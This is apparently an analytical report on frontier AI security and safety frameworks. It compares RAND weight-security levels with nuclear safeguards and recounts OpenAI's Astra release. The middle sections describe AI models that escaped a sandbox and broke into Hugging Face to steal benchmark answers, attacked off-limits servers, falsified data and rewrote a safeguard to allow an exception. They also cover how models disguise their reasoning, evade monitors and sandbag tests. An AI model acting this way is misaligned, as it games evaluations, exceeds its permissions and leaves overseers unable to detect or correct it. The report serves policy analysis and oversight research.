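The closest AI counterpart is a scheme for protecting model weights from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five categories of attacker and a security level to match each. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people at AI companies, and used their judgments to estimate which attackers could carry out which kinds of attack. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 ways to gain access to the weights.

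| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
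| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These attacker profiles work much like design basis threats, and the security levels are tiers of protection. To complete the comparison, a developer has to use its capability thresholds as the categories that determine the tier, as Google DeepMind does in its framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), DeepMind recommends level 2 for models that give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate that research. DeepMind adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4.

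Google DeepMind argues that level 2 is enough for weapons because the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. This argument has the same weakness as Anthropic's reasoning about insiders, because a more capable thief might publish the weights. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging. A state setting the design basis threat would probably start from the most capable likely thief, whatever the thief wanted the model for.

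Some nuclear measures transfer almost directly to AI. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections require a second person to authorise access to the weights, as in the two-person rule. They also limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which delays a thief as a vault wall does. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying even very large files is trivial without a limit on transfer speed. Two terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but about 18 days at 10 megabits per second. Security staff who took two days to notice the theft could stop it only at the slower speed. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need less than five days, so the limit has to allow for compression.

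Level 5 is much harder to transfer, because a developer has to run its weights on servers that answer customers all day, whereas an operator can keep a plutonium vault shut most of the time. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), which drew on RAND's work before publication, describes a developer at this level that stores its weights on a network with no outside connection and allows access only from rooms built for classified information. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software and personnel security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart and five co-authors, May 2026) is a first draft and identifies where government involvement may be necessary. The newsletter writer attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at about level 3, but this is one commentator's estimate.

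### What researchers have taken from other industries

A later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), makes the comparison with nuclear regulation explicitly. It covers seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records and payment cards. Under its strictest proposal for AI, developers of high-risk models would register each model and submit a security plan. A new government body would review the plan, inspect the developer and run its own penetration tests (simulated break-ins). Developers would have to protect against thieves working for a state, and the body could suspend a company's operations.

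The regime for chemical plants is especially relevant because it combined fixed triggers with flexible safeguards. It covered only facilities that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. Each facility had to meet 18 security objectives but could choose its own measures, which it had to set out in a plan for the regulator to review. OpenAI's framework also lets the company choose its safeguards, but no regulator has to review its choice. The legal authority for the chemical programme expired in 2023.

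Mitch and colleagues also found that companies' own assurances were unreliable. The US Department of Defense used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When its inspector general audited a sample in 2019, some contractors lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Health regulators found similar problems when they started to audit organisations that had been assessing themselves. These cases support outside verification, but Mitch and colleagues caution that public data on security performance is too limited to show which regime works best.

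They also identify a weakness in the comparison. Nuclear and electricity regulators could point to serious accidents or failures, while AI has little precedent for a private company's security lapse causing great harm to society. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) objects that, although nuclear and chemical plants need government approval before they can operate, good practice in AI safeguards can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. This is a stronger argument against writing detailed safeguards into law than against the nuclear approach as a whole, since a regulator can specify the type of attacker to defend against and let the developer choose the defences.

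### Nobody can weigh a capability

A plant operator that orders 3 kg of plutonium knows before the material arrives that it will need Category I protection. An AI developer usually learns a model's category only after training, when the model already needs protection, and even then the tests may not settle which category it belongs in.

Mitch and colleagues sort models into tiers by the amount of computation used to train them. Computation can be measured, as weight can, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But 2 kg of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1979, while the same amount of computation produces better models every year. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model trained two years from now would match one that takes nine times as much computation today. The limits for each tier would therefore have to fall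 over time. Computation could still work as an early trigger for the strictest protection, which the developer could relax if later tests showed that the model didn't need it.

### Stolen weights cannot go back

A thief who steals plutonium gets a limited amount and leaves the operator with less, so the operator can discover the loss by weighing what remains. The treaty commits states to help each other recover and return stolen material. None of this works for model weights, because a thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

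A thief could also distribute the model at scale, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, and RAND sees no value in protecting particular copies once a model is public. A nuclear state that loses some material still has good reason to guard the rest, but an AI developer has to prevent the first theft. Protection for model weights therefore needs a larger safety margin than protection for an equally dangerous amount of plutonium.

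Developers also need to protect algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model's training. RAND extended its security levels to cover these in another report. The insights are in code, documents and people's heads rather than in the weights, and they can leak in a conversation, so a vault would protect them even less than it would protect weights.

### The attacker may be a customer

Nuclear protection works because the material is scarce. Lackner and Kara explain that a non-state group might be able to build a crude nuclear device from public information, so access to the material is the main obstacle. Governments can therefore tolerate some spread of knowledge as long as they guard the plutonium. A chatbot provides knowledge and advice, which the nuclear system controls least.

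An AI developer wants large numbers of strangers to use its model, whereas a nuclear plant's customers buy electricity and never touch the fuel. A malicious customer of an AI company can therefore look for a jailbreak without stealing anything. RAND's security levels don't cover this route, because the report that defines them excludes the misuse of legitimate interfaces. A company could therefore reach level 5 while its model still gives dangerous help to a customer who finds a jailbreak.

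Low-enriched fuel is the nearest nuclear equivalent to a safe product, because it can power a reactor but can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. A developer could try to build something similar by leaving dangerous knowledge out of a public model. Most current protections are weaker, because the dangerous ability remains in the model and refusals and classifiers are meant to keep customers from using it.

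Performance testing does transfer to this route. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each company's models in each risk area. It found that some defences were hardened while others were quick and cheap to break, and warned that terrorists refused by one model could look for another. The cost of a jailbreak plays a similar role to the delay in a mock attack, and testers can compare it across companies. A regulator could use it to set a minimum, but these estimates come from random search, so a minimum based on them might be too low to stop an attacker with a better method.

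### Biosafety levels

Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling microbes. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, which staff handle in sealed suits or closed cabinets. Each level combines rules about the building, the equipment and how people work.

Biosafety mainly prevents accidents, such as an infected worker carrying a virus home, while separate biosecurity rules deal with theft. Biosafety is therefore a better model for containing a misaligned AI system than for stopping thieves or malicious customers. Anthropic put protections against misuse and theft under the same level number, although an AI model could need strong protection against one and much less against the other.

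Biosafety levels also depend on what a laboratory does with a pathogen. Staff can handle ordinary blood samples containing HIV at level 2 but should grow large or concentrated quantities of the virus at level 3. Trusted access to AI models follows a similar principle.

Biologists have defined all four biosafety levels, so a laboratory planning to work with Ebola can look up what it has to build, whereas Anthropic left its own level 4 largely undefined.

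## What happened when a model reached a level for which no safeguards had been specified?

Like Anthropic, OpenAI did not specify safeguards for the top level of its scale, Critical. Its only rule was that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met "a Critical standard". It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, which would make a halt unnecessary.

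In August 2026, while its April 2025 Preparedness Framework was still in force, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company released Astra less than four weeks later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two other models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must build a working attack from a known software flaw. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. The models escaped their closed test environment through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. According to Fortune, OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan,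 2026) is the fullest press account of the dispute that followed.

Axios reports that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products were off during the incident, as part of the testing procedure. OpenAI later ran tests on the incident and believes those safeguards would have prevented it, which may well be true. But a model may be most dangerous during testing, when refusals and classifiers are off. The remaining protections are then the sandbox and the staff who monitor it, and both failed in July.

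Several critics argued that the two models had already reached Critical, so OpenAI should have halted their development. OpenAI's definition has two alternatives, and a model needs to meet only one:

- It can find flaws and build working zero-day attacks "of all severity levels" in many hardened real-world critical systems, with no human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

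Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached the level, since they had worked through a weekend, tried different ways in and chained several zero-days. But he conceded that "all severity levels" was vague. The phrase might require flaws in the kernel, the core of an operating system, and it wasn't clear that the models had used any.

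The second alternative fits the incident better. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. They planned and carried out a break-in as a way to pass a test. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target, or that the strategy wasn't new. When Nolan asked, OpenAI made neither argument and pointed to a review it was conducting with outside advisers and oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee.

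Johnson's second complaint is harder to answer. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI had argued that it did not need safeguards against misaligned action because that model lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident reportedly operated on their own for days. So by OpenAI's own reading of the High level, the condition for requiring those safeguards had now been met, at least for any large-scale use inside the company.

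OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol at High, and in September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. In doing so, it rejected the critics' reading. It explained Astra's rating but not why it had kept the other two models below Critical, which Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had asked it to explain.

### August

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and encryption of the weights. It also promised to test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations. Axios'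 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

OpenAI began its two-week training pause in response to Hugging Face, though people often connect it with the Critical finding. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training, while it strengthened its research systems. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

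It also described a faster way to detect problems. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

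These are the most definite requirements OpenAI published that summer. Outsiders could use a future incident report to check whether the company had met them. An hour is much better than a week, and it is short compared with the 12 hours Astra later needed to build an attack on an operating system, so staff would have a good chance of interrupting such work. But an hour would be too long if the agent already had a working exploit or a stolen password, because it could do its damage in minutes.

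On the same day, OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite, prompted by models approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI restarted its largest paused run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

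### Did OpenAI halt?

OpenAI slowed Astra's development and stopped parts of it, but never all of it. Whether this broke the rule depends on what triggers the rule and what ends it.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. On 7 August it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and by the time it made the formal finding, it had worked out what the safeguards had to achieve. The 2025 rule doesn't require that standard to be public, to be in the framework, or to have any particular level of detail. On this reading, OpenAI fulfilled the rule's purpose by continuing only the work that met the new controls and delaying the rest.

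OpenAI had previously treated "cannot rule out" as equivalent to crossing a threshold, most prominently in biology, where it responded by adding safeguards. Here, doing the same would have meant halting development, and the company acted on the doubt only in part. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI merely *forecasts* will reach Critical. Someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected training to stop until a standard existed. In August, OpenAI was writing the controls while the work that satisfied them continued.

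This matters more for the credibility of the rule than for Astra. The partial pause was a sacrifice and seems to have addressed the most urgent danger, another escape. But the people who wanted to continue wrote the conditions for continuing and judged whether they had met them, all within 25 days.

Was there ever a Critical standard? The nearest thing is a passage in the announcement of 1 September, in which OpenAI set two requirements, to apply both during development and before release:

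- The safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from using Astra to develop attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets.
- The model must meet a very high standard of alignment, and the safeguards must also be able to "rapidly detect and contain" any misaligned action that could cause significant real-world harm.

These are sensible objectives. In nuclear terms, OpenAI had said what the guards must stop, but not how many attackers to expect, what they would carry or how soon the guards had to arrive. The framework's appendix suggests measures only as examples, and only for the High level. An engineer at another company couldn't tell from the two requirements whether a different Critical model met them.

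### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

The main evidence came from two long experiments on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, ordinary debugging tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

The first target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours Astra had a working chain of exploits, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The attack would have let an attacker run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web file in the browser. The second target was a hardened operating system. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in it and used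 one to go from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers and withheld the products' names.

Automated tests added less evidence than their scores suggest. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model attacks known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the flaws from its training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days).

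In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, one of which would have let someone without a login read and change data. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

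OpenAI's definition requires success in *many* hardened systems, and it had published two. Given Irregular's result, a strict reader could have argued in September that the rating was premature. OpenAI chose the higher rating, which was cautious because it brought stronger safeguards and a delay. That doubt has since shrunk. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without help. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave them extra access. The institute concluded that the result supported the Critical rating for both.

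### What OpenAI published about the safeguards

In its public summary of the Safeguards Report, OpenAI names three catastrophic scenarios for cybersecurity:

- Someone develops an exploit that can spread by itself from computer to computer through a widely used system.
- Someone disrupts industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure.
- Someone breaks into international financial systems, with losses of many billions of dollars.

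For each scenario, staff assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort that well-funded and smaller groups need to carry out an attack. OpenAI did not publish these assessments, but it did publish many test results, most of them comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 59.0% | 91.5% | Higher |
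| Harmful biology requests refused (SecureBio) | 66.2% | 82.9% | Higher |
| Harmless biology requests allowed (SecureBio) | 99% | 95.3% | Higher |
| Attacks on planted, off-limits servers | 55.4% | 0% | Lower |
| Attempts to get round a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% | Lower |
| Serious misaligned actions in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | Lower |
| Written reasoning disguised on request | 16.1% | 60.9% | Lower |

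Astra improved on every test except the third and the last. The third is the usual downside of stricter refusals, and the last is a weakness in OpenAI's ability to monitor the model.

### Could a malicious user get an attack out of Astra?

The improvement in refusals from 59% to 91.5% is large, though it overstates Astra's advantage, as in the biology test. To avoid testing Astra only on attacks it might have seen in training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack program it had not used in that training. The real system should block more with its classifiers switched on.

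Still, Astra gave unsafe help on about one in 12 cyber prompts. OpenAI ran the same kind of test in five categories, covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, and Astra did worst on cyber, the one area where OpenAI had rated it Critical. It refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts in the other four. OpenAI has a plausible reason for accepting weaker refusals on cyber, since much cyber work is legitimate and hard to distinguish from misuse. But it then has to rely more on monitors and account bans.

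SecureBio's results concern biology, where Astra is at the High level, so they have no bearing on the new requirement. Astra answered about a sixth of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse. SecureBio has noted that such answers vary a lot in risk, so some may have been nearly harmless.

The four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to make the model give help that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave it able to do the task well. Testers measured the second part by running the jailbroken model on ExploitBench. The second requirement is reasonable because a jailbreak that makes the model incompetent is of little use to an attacker. However, the testers may have found weaker jailbreaks that OpenAI did not count.

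OpenAI's automated red-teamers could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which outsiders can't. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks and was still testing those protections when it released the model. Older jailbreaks no longer worked, and neither did systematic variations on them.

A search may find nothing where a more powerful one finds something, which suggests that the result depends on effort. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Judging whether it has succeeded requires knowing the cost of each discovery, but OpenAI published only part of the information needed to calculate it. One part of the automated testing used about 200,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 23 years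 on a single chip, excluding the computing that the attackers used.

The cost per jailbreak also depends on how many the search found. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the search cost $400,000. If it found one jailbreak, that price would deter most criminals. If it found 50, each cost $8,000, which would deter very few. Outside attackers would pay more than OpenAI's testers for the same result because they lack the testers' inside view, but nobody outside the company can say how much more. OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests measuring attackers' success relative to the resources they use, which it calls "success per resources".

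### Would Astra act without authorisation?

To guard against misaligned action, OpenAI relies first on the model's own behaviour. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second, easier target on nearby servers that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted servers in 55.4% of tries. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of tries. OpenAI did not train Astra on this test, so the result is some evidence that a general habit of staying in bounds carried over.

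The UK AI Security Institute got a less comforting result before the release. It set up a difficult security challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident, which is close to what happened in July. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code into open-source projects, created fake identities, and made useful contributions first so that developers would trust it. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it took malicious action in 2 of 500 runs.

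Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but the models in July were not supposed to reach the internet either, and a rate of 2 in 500 would still mean thousands of cases for a model that runs millions of tasks. The main reason to doubt the result is that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the danger is much smaller. The institute warned against taking comfort from this, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before doing things they were not allowed to do. It was still running experiments on this question.

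The same doubt applies to the good results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason, Astra's output included a suspicion that it was being tested, and Apollo had only three days to test the model. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

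OpenAI's best answer is a much larger exercise, in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued 54,218 real coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. Both started from the same point in each task, and another model simulated the computer's responses. A monitor then looked for misaligned actions and graded their severity. It flagged 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's at the second-highest grade or above, which covers actions such as deleting data without permission or disabling monitoring. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer of these flags, so its better behaviour didn't depend on suspicions it voiced.

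At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. In one example OpenAI published, a user asked for an urgent release of unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked the release, and Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception. No task reached the highest grade, which is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. With zero cases in 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000 at the 95% confidence level (3 ÷ 54,218), assuming the monitor would have recognised such a plan.

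### The second layer got weaker

That assumption is the weakest part of the case. OpenAI's second requirement was that safeguards rapidly detect misaligned actions, and its detection depends heavily on reading the reasoning that the model writes as it works. Astra writes less of this reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, omits more of the incriminating parts, and can disguise it better. In one test, the researchers asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer.

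OpenAI also instructed Astra to sabotage its own systems in a simulation and to hide this from monitors. Monitors that saw only the reasoning often missed the sabotage, while a specialised monitor that saw everything, including the model's actions, missed almost none. The monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority, which pages the security team. In one case Astra sent a request to unmonitored servers, and the monitor accepted its explanation that the change was a small, permitted test.

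Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, was harder still to catch. When OpenAI told both models to sandbag and conceal it on a test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagged answers but less than 11% of Astra's. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor, which also saw their actions, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Sandbagging can't have inflated the Critical rating in cybersecurity, because a model cannot fake a working exploit. But the possibility of sandbagging does affect the findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, because both depend on the model having tried.

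Astra evaded the monitors mostly when researchers told it to, and OpenAI found no sign that it can hide a long chain of reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Highly destructive actions are also usually obvious from the actions alone. But in one test, OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some of its successful attacks contained none.

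OpenAI acknowledged all of this on the day of release, in *Safety overview* (2026), and explained why it went ahead. It regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one, and its tests showed that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. This position is coherent, but it relies more on alignment just as monitoring gets worse at detecting alignment failures. Six days later, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

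### From "better than Sol" to "sufficiently minimize"

Almost every result in the published case is a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons show that the safeguards improved, convincingly for refusals and fairly well for behaviour. But the framework requires a different judgement, about whether the remaining risk is small enough.

GPT-5.6 Sol is an awkward comparison for that question because OpenAI had rated it High, not Critical, and it had just taken part in breaking into another company. Astra can also do more damage when it goes wrong. On OpenAI's test of the kinds of software that its own sandboxes use, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. OpenAI says other barriers surround this software, so a single break-in would not let the model escape. But if Astra overstepped its limits half as often as Sol and did four times the damage each time, the expected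 harm would double.

OpenAI's summary doesn't state a pass mark for any safeguard. For each biology capability test in the same system card, OpenAI gives a warning mark, such as 31% on a set of virology questions, and explains how it chose the figure. For the safeguards, it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, but not whether 85% would have stopped the release. OpenAI must have some internal marks, because its framework requires them and it describes the alignment tests that Astra had to take before wider internal use as "blocking". It has also written that it will not accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not give the limit.

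The public summary also gives no overall level of residual risk, even a rough one such as "low", although OpenAI's framework requires the internal report to assess that risk. The summary does acknowledge that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist, that the misalignment monitor may miss things, and that harm can occur before the monitor steps in.

One of OpenAI's two replies is that the internal report contains details that could help attackers, and that the advisory group and the leadership saw those details when they made the decision. This is a good reason to withhold the attack scenarios, the jailbreaks and the exact workings of the monitors, but a poor one to withhold a pass mark or an overall rating. Attackers would gain little from learning that the safeguards had to withstand a certain number of hours of outside testing, and Anthropic publishes a rating for each of its main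 risks.

The stronger reply is that OpenAI limited the release and could change it afterward. It first gave a small group of vetted testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It made the public safeguards stricter than it ultimately wants, accepting that they would interrupt legitimate work, and kept a team on call around the clock to deal with new jailbreaks. Because customers use Astra on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer needs less certainty before release if mistakes are easy to notice and reverse. This applies to a jailbreak that someone reports, but only partly to misuse that nobody notices, and not to a worm that is already spreading.

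The published evidence makes it reasonable to believe that Astra's safeguards were much stronger than those of any earlier OpenAI model, and that most people trying to misuse it in September would have failed. But an outsider could not conclude that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk without trusting the company on how much risk remained and how much it was willing to accept.

### Guidance after the release

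OpenAI's later proposals would require more than it published for Astra. If OpenAI had already been following its September paper on safety cases, it would have had to write out its argument for restarting its largest run on 28 August, including the steps from test results to acceptable risk. The argument might still have had gaps, but critics could have examined it if OpenAI had published it.

In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. This would also have reversed the order of events with Astra. OpenAI discovered during development that the model might have reached the threshold, and worked out over the following weeks what safeguards would be sufficient.

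As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published the revised Preparedness Framework it announced three and a half months earlier. The April 2025 rule therefore still stands, and OpenAI has meanwhile introduced another model it rates Critical, GPT-6 Cyber.

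## Can a developer justify release by the small risk it adds?

OpenAI made its public case for Astra mostly by comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A developer can instead compare a new model with what rivals have already released, and argue that attackers could get similar help elsewhere. This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Absolute risk, by contrast, is the harm the model could do with its safeguards in place, compared with a world that has no such models.

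Suppose 100 people a year try to build a weapon, and two companies have equally capable models. The table shows how many people succeed, depending on which company has released its model without safeguards.

| Models available | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Company A's only | 3 |
| Company B's only | 3 |
| Both | 3.1 |

Suppose company A releases a model that adds 2 successful attacks a year. Company B then releases an equally dangerous model, which adds only 0.1 attacks a year because nearly everyone who wanted help could already get it from A's model. Together, the two models add 2.1 attacks a year. If each company had promised to add no more than one attack a year, B would have kept its promise if judged by marginal risk but broken it if judged by absolute risk.

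The blame also depends on which company releases first. Had B released first, B would have added two attacks a year and A only 0.1. Averaging over both orders gives each company (2 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 1.05 attacks a year, which accounts for all 2.1. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, is a fair way to share the blame, but it doesn't settle whether B should release, since B's decision still changes the total by only 0.1 while A's model is available. If only one company later withdrew its model, attacks would fall by just 0.1 a year, so preventing all 2.1 would require both to withdraw.

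### What the companies allow themselves

OpenAI wrote a rule in April 2025 for the case where a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- It judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
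- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

These conditions apply only when OpenAI changes its requirements. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI does not require public notice of this step. A rival's careless release could therefore lead the group to accept safeguards it would otherwise have rejected, without any change to the written requirements and without the public knowing. OpenAI could fix this by stating in each system card whether rivals' models affected the judgment.

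Anthropic's rule has changed more. Its 2023 policy, as Williams and Freund recount, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards in a much more ordinary situation, where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, it promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

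In version 3, which dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic made the comparison with rivals an acknowledged part of its reasoning and attached procedures to it. It must say when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If it judges that the risk across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by its small share, it must also explain:

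- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. When marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. Williams and Freund say this approval is necessary whenever the decision rests partly on marginal risk, but the policy's wording is narrower. The officer also makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, and so can help determine whether a decision they share with the chief executive needs the board's and the Trust's approval.

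Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff judging whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable may consider, among other factors, what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if other companies protect similar models no better. It requires an internal review, and a safety case when a model has reached one of its more serious thresholds, but it doesn't set conditions like OpenAI's for using rivals' weak protections to justify release.

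Google does not list rivals' models among its considerations for misaligned action. This makes sense because the argument from marginal risk depends on substitution. An attacker who can't use one company's model may use another's, but a rival's badly behaved agent doesn't reduce the damage that Google's own agent could do inside Google.

Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', to anticipate risks. Staff also draw on evaluations and reported incidents from other relevant models when they assess the remaining risk. However, a model rated High must have safeguards that reduce its risk to "moderate or lower", the level at which it could not substantially contribute to any of Meta's threat scenarios. Meta also gives an example of a threshold that does not change with competitors' models. On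 a set of biological requests called BioTIER, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against a typical range of jailbreak attacks. The second figure is low, since more than half of attacks could succeed, but critics can object to it because the threshold is public.

| Company | When rivals' models count | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
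| OpenAI | When lowering its requirements | Meet the three conditions |
| OpenAI | In every judgment of sufficiency | Nothing further in public |
| Anthropic | When industry-wide risk is high and it cites its small share | Four explanations; approval by the board and Trust if the argument plays a major role |
| Google | In judging misuse risk and security | Internal review; a safety case at the more serious thresholds |
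| Meta | In testing and in assessing remaining risk | Bring risk to "moderate or lower" |

### Two baselines in one framework

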